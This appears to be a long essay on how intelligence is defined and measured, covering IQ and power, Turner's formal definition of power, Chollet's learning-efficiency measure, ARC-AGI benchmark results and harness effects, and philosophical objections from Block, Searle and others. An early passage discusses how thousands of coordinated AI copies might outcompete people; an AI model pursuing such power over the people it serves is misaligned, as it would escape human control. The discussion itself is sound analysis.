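### Why the cleverest person doesn't rule

A reader of Patel's essay asked whether Trump would be more effective at achieving his goals with ten more IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If the first answer is yes and the second is no, intelligence is an important source of power, even though Patel showed that the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. The reader added that charisma, desire for power and a taste for risk matter too.

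A calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose power and cognitive ability each follow a normal curve and have a correlation of 0.3, the same as Zagorsky's figure for income. Someone with one-in-a-million power is about 4.75 standard deviations above average in power. But on average, such a person is only 0.3 × 4.75, or about 1.4, standard deviations above average in ability. That is an IQ of about 121, which nearly 80,000 people in every million exceed.

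The Swedish chief executives fit this pattern. They weren't exceptionally clever as a group, but only about one in twenty at the large companies scored below the 46th percentile. Few men got the job without roughly average ability, and many with far more than that didn't get it.

Another reply is that people differ too little in intelligence for comparisons among them to show how much it matters. If ability varied ten times as much in the same calculation, while each extra point still had the same effect and nothing else changed, the correlation between ability and power would rise from 0.3 to about 0.95. Similarly, fuel explains little about who wins a motor race when every car has a full tank, even though a car with an empty tank would lose.

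This is a good reason not to apply Patel's correlation to machines or to other species. It doesn't establish that the correlation would be 0.95, because "nothing else changed" is a large assumption. Vinding objects that a lion differs from a person in body and culture as well as in brain. The effect of each extra point might also shrink at high levels, and the Swedish and Finnish results on top earners conflict on whether it does. An IQ score also ranks people only against other people, so we can't use it to judge whether the distance between an average person and von Neumann is small compared with the distance between a person and some other kind of mind.

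The last reply is that an AI system might not need the authority a human ruler needs. No single person can do everything, so a ruler depends on other people, who have to trust or fear the ruler. One reader who answered Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined thousands of nearly identical copies of a very capable system, all pursuing the same goals. Any one copy might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill. Another reader pointed out that such a system can also pass memories between copies, so it is already a collective.

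Patel partly agrees, since he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means. He doubts only that a single AI will do it by outthinking everyone. If a firm's thousands of copies share a goal, it makes little practical difference whether we call them one agent or many. The copies would still need electricity, customers and legal permission, all of which people control for now. But the reply supports Patel's main distinction, because making a thousand copies of a system greatly increases what they can do together without making any one of them cleverer.

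### Comparing rulers in the same office

The obvious fix is to compare agents that have the same resources. Suppose a ruler's reign could end in any of 1,024 equally likely ways, and he gets the one he likes best. His optimisation power, which measures how rarely an outcome at least that good would come up by chance, is 10 bits. Now suppose a typical holder of the same office, pursuing the same goals, would have got the sixteenth-best outcome. An outcome at least that good would come up 1 time in 64, so the typical holder scores 6 bits. The 4-bit difference is credited to the ruler rather than his office.

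Under this method, a dictator gets no extra credit if he did no better with his army than his predecessor would have, and neither does an heir who merely keeps the family firm running.

Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence compares powerful and powerless agents fairly, because it treats an army, like an eagle's wings, as part of the environment. If we could put Stalin and a filing clerk through the test, each would face some environments where thousands of soldiers follow the agent's orders and others where nobody does. Stalin couldn't take his soldiers with him between environments, so he would score higher than the clerk only if he chose better actions in the same environments.

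Power also has a formal definition. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), and it attaches to a position instead of an agent. To find the power of a position, take a range of possible goals, work out how well a perfect player could do at each of them from there, and average the results:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over goals R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

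Here, s is the position and R(s) is the reward the goal assigns to being there. V*(s) is the highest total reward anyone starting from s could expect, with later rewards discounted at the rate γ. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the rewards still to come, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

For example, a corridor might lead to a single room where you must then stay. If each goal gives the room a random value between 0 and 1, the corridor's power is 1/2, the room's average value. A corridor with three such rooms has a power of 3/4, because a perfect player will pick the best room, and the highest of three such random values averages 3/4. Adding rooms increases the corridor's power, which is the same no matter who is standing in it.

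Turner and colleagues assume perfect play and compare positions, so a chess beginner and a grandmaster have equal power if they take over the same position. Stalin's office had great power in this sense, and would have had just as much if a fool had held it, although a fool would have wasted most of it. Legg and Hutter instead compare agents across the same set of environments.

### What counts as a resource?

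Equal resources are hard to define because we first have to decide what counts as a resource and what counts as part of the agent. An army is clearly a resource, but charm is harder to classify. Vinding mentions good looks and an attractive voice as traits that help people and have nothing to do with intelligence in the usual sense. But a charming person also notices what others want and finds the right thing to say, which takes thought. Legg and Hutter's approach treats the person's face as part of the environment and the choice of words as part of the agent.

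The same split counts a man's memory as part of him and his notebook as part of his environment, even though a man who remembers every name he hears and a man who writes them all down may behave identically at a party. Vinding would say that memory and notebook are both tools, and that thinking itself is a collection of tools. If he is right, a tester who equalised every tool would have no differences left to measure.

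The approach also counts more traits as intelligence than most psychologists would. Persistence and emotional stability affect which actions a person chooses, so they are part of the agent, and a conscript who stays calm and keeps trying will score higher. The trait that best predicted who became a chief executive is therefore partly a form of intelligence under the goal-achievement definition. Patel's complaint that the powerful aren't especially good at manipulating abstract concepts is a much weaker objection to a definition this broad.

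The choice of a typical office-holder as the benchmark also matters. The median large-company chief executive has more cognitive ability than 83 percent of men, so a chief executive who does no better than his peers may still be cleverer than most people. To compare him with people in general, a tester would have to ask what an average man would have achieved in the job.

The number of bits that ability adds also varies with the situation. Suppose that without the office a typical person would score 1 bit and our ruler 2. His ability adds one bit without the office and four with it, because good judgement is more useful to someone who can act on it. Neither figure is the true one, and Legg and Hutter's formula averages over many such situations, so the answer again depends on how it weights them.

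The tester also has to decide when the comparison starts. Stalin was a cobbler's son who didn't inherit his position. If we start in 1930, we treat his authority as a resource and credit him only for what he did with it, but if we start in 1900, we also count gaining that authority as an achievement. Some of the credit for gaining it would go to his skill at winning allies and removing opponents, and some to luck, but one career is too little evidence to say how much.

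## Should learning count for more than achievement?

How we judge a person's skill depends on when we start observing them. Some psychologists and AI researchers think the amount of practice people needed to reach a level of skill is better evidence of their intelligence than the level itself.

Herbert Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity" in 1921, but his later research made that definition harder to defend. In *The Ability to Learn* (1946), he reported that people's improvement with practice had little to do with their intelligence test scores, and he concluded that learning ability and intelligence are different. That conclusion probably goes too far. Someone who starts near the top has little room to improve, and a gain is less precise than either of the two imprecise scores used to calculate it. But his results suggest that improvement alone is a poor measure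 of the ability to learn. We also need to know what the learner knew at the start and how much help it got.

### Buying skill

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a similar point about machines in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building their own knowledge into it or giving it unlimited practice. Deep Blue relied heavily on chess knowledge that IBM's team had built in. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, relied on practice, playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of games against itself. Chollet thinks results like these mostly reflect the intelligence of the engineers.

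Suppose two systems learn to add whole numbers and both get 99 percent of sums right, but one needed ten worked examples and the other ten million. They are equally skilled at addition, and a shopkeeper who only wants to add up bills could use either. But if the shopkeeper later needs multiplication, the first system will probably learn it from a handful of examples, while the second may need millions more.

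Chollet therefore equates intelligence with efficient learning, which he calls skill-acquisition efficiency. In simplified form, his formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

The tester chooses which tasks go into the average, a set Chollet calls the scope. He doubts that any system can be intelligent regardless of the kind of task, so he would compare machines with people over the tasks that people can learn. "Value" is how much the tester cares about a system reaching the required skill at a task. A system that never reaches that skill gets no credit for the task.

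Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond the training. Suppose the task is addition and none of the worked examples involves carrying. The shortest program that fits the examples adds each column separately, so it gets 27 + 15 wrong. If the shortest program that adds correctly is 1,000 bits long, and starting from the column-by-column program would save 600 bits, the other 400 are new. The generalisation difficulty is then 400 out of 1,000, or 0.4. If the examples had covered carrying, the difficulty would be zero, and a system would earn no credit for learning to add from them.

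Prior knowledge is the share of those 1,000 bits that the system contained before training. Each training example then adds to experience the share that it offered and the system still lacked at that point. An example adds nothing if the system already knows what it teaches. If the system fails to learn something the first time, the same information counts again when a later example repeats it.

Say both systems started with half of the solution, so each has prior knowledge of 0.5. The quick learner took in the rest from its ten examples, so its experience is also 0.5. With a value of 1, it scores 0.4 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.4. The slow learner missed so much that its ten million examples count as 3.5 of experience, and it scores 0.4 ÷ (0.5 + 3.5), or 0.1.

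Because the formula adds prior knowledge to experience, a calculator with the whole solution built in has a prior knowledge of 1 and an experience of 0, and ties with the quick learner at 0.4. Chollet guards against this by using tasks that the developers haven't seen, so they can't build in the solutions. Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because it relies on the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's does.

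### Adapting with too little

Pei Wang defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. His definition also puts learning first, but it describes how a system works and doesn't measure how much intelligence it has. Wang uses "insufficient" to mean that the system has finite computing power, has to respond in real time, and must accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. Chollet's formula, by contrast, leaves out computing time, so a system that thought for a year about each of its ten examples would score no lower. However, Wang doesn't require success, so a system that adapts sensibly but fails can still be intelligent by his definition.

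*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) uses four criteria for judging definitions of intelligence, which Wang adapted from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A good definition should stay close to the ordinary meaning of the word, be exact, help scientists find general laws, and be simple. Chen objects that a phrase like "learn well" can mean different things for people and machines. Chollet's definition is more exact than Woodrow's or Wang's because it specifies what to count, but it is much less simple.

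### Puzzles without words

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. A typical task shows the solver about three pairs of small coloured grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling each enclosed area with yellow. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the matching second grid exactly. The tasks require no words or facts, only what Chollet calls core knowledge: an understanding that objects hold together and that some things pursue goals, and a little counting and geometry.

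ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, later conceded that brute-force program search could probably solve a large share of the tasks in the first version. Such a search tries huge numbers of combinations of simple rules until one fits the examples, so its success is weak evidence of general intelligence.

The second version was harder for machines. In the 2025 competition, 1,455 teams entered and the best scored 24 percent, at a cost of 20 cents per task (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A year later the researcher Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent, and four teams passed 85 percent (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Her system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Commercial models improved just as quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5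 percent on the first version and 95.8 percent on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

### Games without a stated goal

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees coloured shapes on a grid and has a few possible actions, but isn't told what the actions do or what counts as winning, because working out the goal is part of the test.

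The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* includes two failures from 160 recorded games that ARC Prize analysed. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture in the corner of the screen. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never put the two together. In another game, about combinations of keys, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did worse because of its prior knowledge, identifying the game as possibly Breakout, the old arcade game with a bat and bricks.

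Scores depend on how many actions a player needs, which is a rough measure of experience. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

Score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions and the machine needs 20, the machine scores 25 percent. If it needs 100, it scores 1 percent. The maximum score on a level is 100 percent, and later levels count for more. Thinking between moves doesn't count against the score.

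The sources disagree about the human baseline. At launch, The Decoder described it as the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described it as the median number of actions taken by the people who finished the level, from tests on about 500 members of the public.

People can solve every game, but an average person wouldn't necessarily score 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC's game logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. That fits the stricter baseline better, though players who gave up would also have lowered the average.

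The leading models scored close to zero at first and took about six months to pass 60 percent. The table below gives scores with ARC Prize's standard software and with software that uses the features each company designed for its own models.

| 2026 | Model | Standard software | Company's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
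| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figure for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and Faisal gives the standard scores for the last three models. ARC Prize doesn't specify in its list of results which software produced the 97.7 percent for Fable 5.2, but the Argon and GPT-6.2 scores on the same list match those obtained with company features. In the separate competition for open-source systems, the best entry scored 72.56 percent in December, and the $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed.

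### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ because the model was run with different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each position, passes on its moves and controls what it can see of earlier turns. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserved the model's private reasoning between moves and summarised long histories.

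The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. At the same "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter, a gap of 45 points, which is even larger than the gap between the headline scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best standard result. The adapter runs used fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes, and finished faster on the games solved in both setups.

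OpenAI had complained about the harness before Astra came out. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol lost all its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves were lost too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. A person who forgot every thought between moves would probably seem unintelligent too, so the low score came partly from conditions that made Sol's performance understate its competence.

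Some extra software does give a model outside knowledge of a game. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game for which someone had written a custom harness, and zero on an unfamiliar game. The programmer had already worked out how to play, which would count as prior knowledge under Chollet's formula. Preserving a model's own reasoning adds no such knowledge. Chollet made a similar distinction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ruling out software made for the test but accepting general settings that every customer can use.

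By that rule, 99.9 percent is a legitimate score for Astra, but it measures the model together with a way of remembering. As with the man and his notebook, the question is whether memory is part of the agent, in which case the standard harness takes away some of Astra's mind, or a resource that the adapter adds. The choice can even change the ranking, since Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by about two on ARC Prize's list.

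The standard harness is still useful for comparing models because it keeps their surroundings the same. Some news reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but those scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra, a large gain that changes in the harness don't explain.

### Whose prior knowledge?

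Astra also learned quickly by human standards. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

But Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge as well as experience, and the test counts only actions inside the game. A language model's training data includes a large part of everything people have written. Whether we call that prior knowledge or experience, it belongs in the denominator and would lower Astra's score if anyone could measure it. People also bring years of ordinary life to the test, as well as abilities that evolved. To compare them fairly with Astra, a tester would have to decide whether to count evolution as part of a person's learning or start at birth.

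The ARC tests avoid this calculation by using tasks for which core knowledge should be enough. This works only if the tester has the right list of core knowledge. Chollet based his list on research on infants, so it suits a comparison with people, but a fish probably starts life knowing more about currents than about enclosed shapes. He accepts this restriction because he set out to measure how well machines learn the kinds of things that people learn.

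Developers can also make good use of a shared list of allowed knowledge. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built detectors for core knowledge into a program with no neural network. It scored 13.33 percent on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of ordinary computing per task. This isn't cheating, because the test allows the kind of knowledge the detectors cover. But part of the program's skill came from Case and Danger, who decided what to build in.

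### Training for the test

Once a test is published, developers can train a model for it without knowing the hidden games, because they can make thousands of similar ones. This training adds prior knowledge that the test doesn't detect, so the model's score can rise even if the model is no better at learning.

There are signs that this happened with Opus 5. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzles, it improved far less over the previous Opus model than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on games of this type, but The Decoder notes that his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out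 a broader improvement in reasoning.

Keeping games secret helps somewhat. One competitor told ARC Prize (2026) that results on the public games were not a reliable guide to results on the scored ones, so practice on the public set didn't carry over completely. But developers can still train on similar games. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world.

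ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, meant to test the ability to invent new ideas. If intelligence is efficiency at learning unfamiliar things, the tasks have to change once they become familiar, though critics may call this moving the goalposts. Legg and Hutter noted that some people once regarded memory and arithmetic as hallmarks of human intelligence, until machines made both trivial. The drawback of changing the tasks is that scores on successive versions aren't comparable, so we can't use them to track how much better machines have become at learning.

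### Fast learners who achieve little

A student might learn every subject in a week and never do anything with them. Chollet's measure would give the student a high score, but someone who defines intelligence as getting results would not. Chollet partly answers this objection, because his formula gives credit only for tasks on which the learner reaches the required skill. But the formula doesn't measure whether the learner ever uses the skill.

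Chen sees a similar gap in the view that intelligence is the ability to predict. Someone could foresee everything and gain nothing from it, so Chen adds the ability to benefit from predictions. If we defined intelligence as the ability to learn and to benefit from what is learned, the definition would be closer to one based on achievement. It would also bring back the problem of resources, since a student may achieve little because they are poor or ill.

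The more useful measure depends on the decision. A patient who needs an operation tomorrow should choose an experienced surgeon over a student who learns twice as fast. A hospital choosing whom to train in a technique that nobody has mastered should care more about how fast the candidates learn.

### Does success already include learning?

Legg and Hutter reply that success in many environments already requires learning. Built-in knowledge could replace learning on a long list of environments, but no finite agent could contain separate solutions to all the environments in their formula, so their reply works for the formula. The reply works less well for real tests, which cover a few hundred environments at most, and it fails if the developers know what those environments are.

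The two definitions also treat slow learning differently. Chollet's divides by the experience a learner needs. In Legg and Hutter's formula, slow learning lowers the score only through the rewards missed while learning, so the size of the penalty depends on the time scale.

Suppose each of our two adding systems sees one example per turn and starts earning a point per turn only after it has seen enough examples. After 1,000 turns, the system that needs ten examples has 990 points and the system that needs ten million has none. After ten billion turns, the slow learner has 99.9 percent as many points as the quick one. How much the speed of learning affects measured success therefore depends on how many turns we count.

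Fast learners score much higher under Legg and Hutter's formula if the most heavily weighted environments give their rewards early, but an agent that learns very slowly can score almost as well if those rewards come late.

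## Can a system achieve goals without intelligence, or be intelligent without goals?

If intelligence is judged only by results, an agent without any could seem intelligent. Some critics describe systems that would get results this way, while others point to intelligent people who achieve very little.

### A table of every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply. Its builders list all the typed conversations that would fit into an hour and keep those in which the machine's half sounds like a sensible person. Each time a human judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. Because it looks up the whole conversation so far, not just the last remark, it can appear to remember a sick dog the judge mentioned early on and print a question about it at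 the end.

Most people feel that this machine isn't intelligent, because its builders did all the thinking beforehand. Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet only one of them might be intelligent. Block claimed only that some inner designs don't produce intelligence, not that intelligence requires a particular one.

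One reply is that nobody could build the table. Suppose the judge has only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, and the conversation lasts 30 turns. The machine then needs replies for 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine that did well in long and varied conversations would have to do something cleverer than look up replies. So behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence even if Block is right about what intelligence is.

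In *Intelligent Behaviour*, the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo uses this reply to defend his own account, which counts a system as intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed and responsive to past experience. He means the account as a practical guide for scientists and expects it to fail in a few contrived cases. Legg and Hutter can't use this defence as easily, because they offer a definition and their top-ranked agent, AIXI, is also impossible to build.

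They accept the conclusion instead. If an agent succeeds in a huge range of environments, they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Block's own table would score low because it can only chat for an hour. But a bigger table could match any agent's score as closely as anyone likes. Most of the formula's weight falls on a limited number of environments, each with a limited total reward, so a table that copied the agent's choices in those environments for long enough would score almost the same.

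Anyone who finds this unacceptable can also require efficiency, as Ray Kurzweil does, which rules out the table because it needs too much memory. Legg and Hutter can't add that requirement because their definition leaves out limits on computing. Their choice makes sense for engineers, who mainly want to know how well a machine works, but a biologist who wants to know how a crow solved a problem has more reason to side with Block.

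### Understanding and consciousness

The philosopher John Searle raised a related objection. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room, following rules that tell him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to the ones that come in. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but the man understands none of it.

Legg and Hutter answer that if understanding affects how well a system performs, their formula already measures it in part, because the formula covers performance in every well-defined situation. If understanding doesn't affect performance, they say it has no practical importance to someone building powerful machines, and they aren't sure how anyone would define it. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and free will, though they expect creativity to make a real difference in challenging environments. They don't claim that any of these things are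 unreal, and their answer leaves Searle's question open for anyone who cares about understanding for reasons other than building powerful machines.

Most of the objections Legg and Hutter met at conferences were less interesting. The most common was that an equation for intelligence is obviously wrong. One of them chased a critic who said this out of the building and down the street, begging him to explain why. The next most common objection was that the equation is obviously right and everybody already knew it. Legg and Hutter grant that the equation follows fairly easily if you accept rewards as the best way to describe AI, but not everybody does.

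Other critics doubted that a computer could simulate every environment, since the universe might not be computable. Legg and Hutter reply that no known law of physics, including quantum theory, requires anything a computer couldn't calculate given enough time. Even if someone found an exception, an agent that coped with a wide range of computable environments would probably still do well in ours.

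### Bacteria

Legg and Hutter give an example of success without intelligence. Psychologists can check a child's IQ test against later success at school, but it's hard to say what counts as success for an animal. Legg and Hutter remark that if it were survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

The bacteria example relies on the same intuition as the salmon objection, that thriving isn't the same as being clever. It is a good objection to equating intelligence with reproductive success, which Legg and Hutter don't do. Bacteria multiply quickly because they are small and divide often. If a bacterium controlled an animal's body and were rewarded for finding its way through a maze, it would do very badly, as it would in most other environments.

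Chen also cites tardigrades, microscopic animals that survive freezing and high pressure, and viruses that infect several species. These examples also fail as objections to Legg and Hutter's definition. A tardigrade survives freezing because of its body, which their formula treats as part of the environment, not because it chooses good actions. Chen's jumping spiders are a better example because they adapt their movements to their prey, but for that reason it seems right to credit them with a little intelligence.

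Whether bacteria are at all intelligent depends partly on how we use the word. On a liberal view, almost every living thing has some intelligence. Coelho Mollo prefers a threshold, because scientists can already describe simple organisms as having cognition, and calling them slightly intelligent as well adds little. Legg and Hutter's formula has no threshold, so even a random agent scores above zero.

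### Brute force

People once regarded chess as a test of deep thought, but Legg and Hutter note that a computer can play it largely by brute-force search, trying huge numbers of moves and replies. This seems unintelligent because we expect a clever player to see which few moves are worth considering.

Brute force alone can't look very far ahead, though. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead (counting both players) means checking 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play. A computer that checked a billion lines a second would finish in under a second, but it would need about 17 years to look twelve moves ahead. Strong programs therefore need ways to ignore bad moves, which is part of what we admire in human players.

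A more basic reply is that Deep Blue seems unintelligent because it could only play chess. Coelho Mollo is willing to call its moves rational, but not to call it intelligent. If a program used the same laborious method to learn languages, repair engines and run a business, few people would still refuse to call it intelligent just because it tried more possibilities than we do. Anyone who accepts Legg and Hutter's ranking already accepts this, because AIXI considers every computable environment.

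### A predictor that wants nothing

Suppose a machine can accurately predict what would happen in any situation, but has no goals and never acts. Legg and Hutter would not give it a high score. They criticise intelligence tests that only require people to continue a sequence, because "succeeding in the real world requires you to be more than an insightful spectator."

Yet the machine would be very useful to anyone who did have goals. A chess beginner could ask it what would follow from each legal move, choose the move with the best result, and beat a grandmaster. The beginner contributes only the goal of winning, so most of the skill must come from the machine.

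To act on its own, the machine would still need a goal, a way to think of possible actions and a way to judge their results. In chess the rules determine the possible actions, but in business much of the difficulty is thinking of a good option at all. As Chen says, someone can predict very well and still come up with few things to do. Even without these, the machine has a large part of what makes agents successful, so a measure that gives it a score of zero measures whole agents rather than the abilities inside them.

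Chen also thinks prediction can't be enough for intelligence because hardly anyone calls a weather-forecasting system intelligent. But such systems predict only the weather, and that narrowness explains just as well why people don't call them intelligent.

### People who can't act or don't want to

Locked-in syndrome leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed. A physicist with this condition may achieve very little, but nobody would say she has become stupid. Coelho Mollo, whose account of intelligence depends on behaviour, says that in cases like this we need other evidence, such as whether she still has the tendencies that would produce intelligent behaviour if nothing blocked them. A tester can often get this evidence by asking questions, because many patients can still answer by blinking or moving their eyes.

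A paralyzed person can still score as intelligent under Legg and Hutter's formula, because it counts her body as part of her environment and also scores her choices in many other environments. Chen describes the reverse case, in which a man climbs into a robot with superhuman strength and speed. He can now solve many more problems, but he is no more intelligent than before.

The formula does worse with people who could act but don't want to. Suppose two people each solve 10 out of 100 puzzles on a dull afternoon. Then someone offers them £1,000 for each correct answer, and the first solves 90 while the second solves 15. The first had the ability all along but lacked a goal that would make them use it. Testers can easily miss this. In the marshmallow experiment, children could have more marshmallows if they waited, and researchers took waiting as a sign of good judgement. But Chen points out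 that a child who doesn't like marshmallows has no reason to wait.

The obvious fix is to ask what an agent could achieve if it tried. Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition allows this because it defines intelligence as an "ability". But their formula counts only what the agent actually achieves, so the cat that would rather sleep than earn a treat gets a low score.

However, "could if she tried" can refer to trying hard today or to working at something over time. Another physicist, who never cared about sprinting, might take 20 seconds to run 100 metres. If she tried her hardest today, she might take 18, and we would learn about her legs. If she had a year and badly wanted to reach 15, we could also see how well she chose a coach, planned her training and noticed what wasn't working, which is mainly where her intelligence would show.

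The repair also needs a limit, because almost anything could succeed if we changed enough of it. We should change only what the agent wants, not its knowledge or way of thinking. Like averaging optimisation power over many goals, this works only for agents that can take on new goals. Money or curiosity can give an idle person a new goal, so the repaired definition works for idle people. It doesn't work for the pure predictor, because engineers would have to build a different machine to get one that wants anything.

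Some philosophers would reject the separation of ability from motivation. *Street Smarts* (Curry, 2021) explains that Gilbert Ryle thought being intelligent requires both the means and the inclination to think and act well. This is partly true over a lifetime, because someone who isn't curious for thirty years will learn less and practice thinking less, so a lack of interest can turn into a lack of ability. But the person who solved 90 puzzles for money already had the ability to solve them an hour earlier.

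### Where do agents and goals come from?

Even a corrected definition assumes an agent that already exists and a goal that somebody has already specified. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, argue that this skips the most important part, because intelligence begins when something first picks out the problem to solve, before anyone solves it. Babies, for example, start learning to talk without a well-defined goal.

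They consider a "universal goal" as a way around this and conclude that the idea is absurd. Any action that served some aims within such a goal would work against others. For example, climbing a tree serves the goal of reaching the top but defeats the goal of staying on the ground. An agent needs a particular goal to have any reason to prefer one action to another.

Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by testing an agent on one goal at a time and then combining the results. But by the no-free-lunch argument, a clever agent can outscore other agents only if some goals get more weight than others.

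Weinbaum and Veitas also object that the definition draws a fixed line between the agent and its environment. This is a real limitation, because nothing an agent does in Legg and Hutter's formula can change its rule for choosing actions, whereas a man who drinks a bottle of whisky changes how he will make his next decision. The complaint that the definition leaves out environments with other intelligent agents goes too far, because the formula includes any environment that a computer could simulate, and a simulation can contain agents that learn and change their aims. The formula leaves out only agents that no computer could simulate, such as another AIXI.

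They instead treat intelligence as the process through which agents, objects and goals become distinct, and call it open-ended intelligence. They concede that nobody can ever describe this idea clearly. It might help to explain how minds develop, but it gives a tester nothing to measure. A definition of intelligence also doesn't need to explain where intelligence comes from, any more than a definition of height needs to explain growth.

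The point about finding problems is harder to dismiss, because scientists admire people who ask good questions as well as those who answer them. Under the goal-achievement definition, asking a good question can count as intelligent when it helps achieve a larger goal, such as curing a disease. But the definition doesn't assess whether the larger goal is a good one, so a system can count as intelligent for pursuing a foolish goal cleverly.

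### Intelligent according to whom?

Curry thinks we should look at what people are doing when they call someone smart. In his view, they mean that the person is better than others at solving intellectual problems the speaker thinks are worth solving. Speakers value different problems, so two of them can disagree without either being wrong.

Curry's main example comes from Usenge, a village in Kenya where more than 95 percent of the children have had illnesses caused by parasites. The psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested the children's knowledge of herbal remedies, which the children use to treat themselves and others. This knowledge did not correlate with abstract reasoning, and children who knew more about remedies tended to know less English vocabulary, which they learn at school. Many families there place little value on formal schooling, and some people won't take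 a studious child as an apprentice. Curry says that a child who leaves school to learn practical skills may be intelligent to her uncle and unintelligent to an American teacher, and that both are right.

The vocabulary result can be explained without such a strong conclusion. Children who spend more time at school have less time to learn about herbs, so children with equal ability could end up knowing different things. The missing correlation with abstract reasoning is harder for believers in a general ability to explain, because they would expect quick learners to learn more of whatever they study. They could argue that some of the quickest children had focused on school, but they would need evidence.

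On Curry's view, the uncle chooses which problems matter, but he can still be wrong about whether the child is good at solving them. Two speakers who weight the same problems differently can agree about everything a child can do and still disagree about how intelligent she is, as with the fish, the eagle and the eel.

The weakness in Curry's account is its reliance on the word "intellectual". Without that word, a sprinter would count as intelligent to anyone who thought sprinting was worthwhile. But to explain why herbal medicine is an intellectual problem and sprinting isn't, we need some idea of what intelligence is. His account is better as a description of how people use the word "intelligent" than as a guide to what to measure.

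### Six definitions and a seventh

If speakers can reasonably use the word "intelligence" in different ways, a scientist may prefer to ask which definition is most useful. Rudolf Carnap recommended this for concepts like probability, where he thought no definition was simply right or wrong. One of his examples was the word "fish", which used to cover whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that departed from ordinary usage but let them state more general facts.

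Chen applies Carnap's four criteria to six definitions and then to one of his own. He breaks fruitfulness down into whether researchers can test for the quality and whether the results carry over to the real world. His verdicts are roughly these:

| Intelligence as | Similarity to ordinary meaning | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ score | Poor | Good | High for people, doubtful for machines | Poor |
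| Solving complex problems | Mixed | Poor | Weak for very able systems | Excellent |
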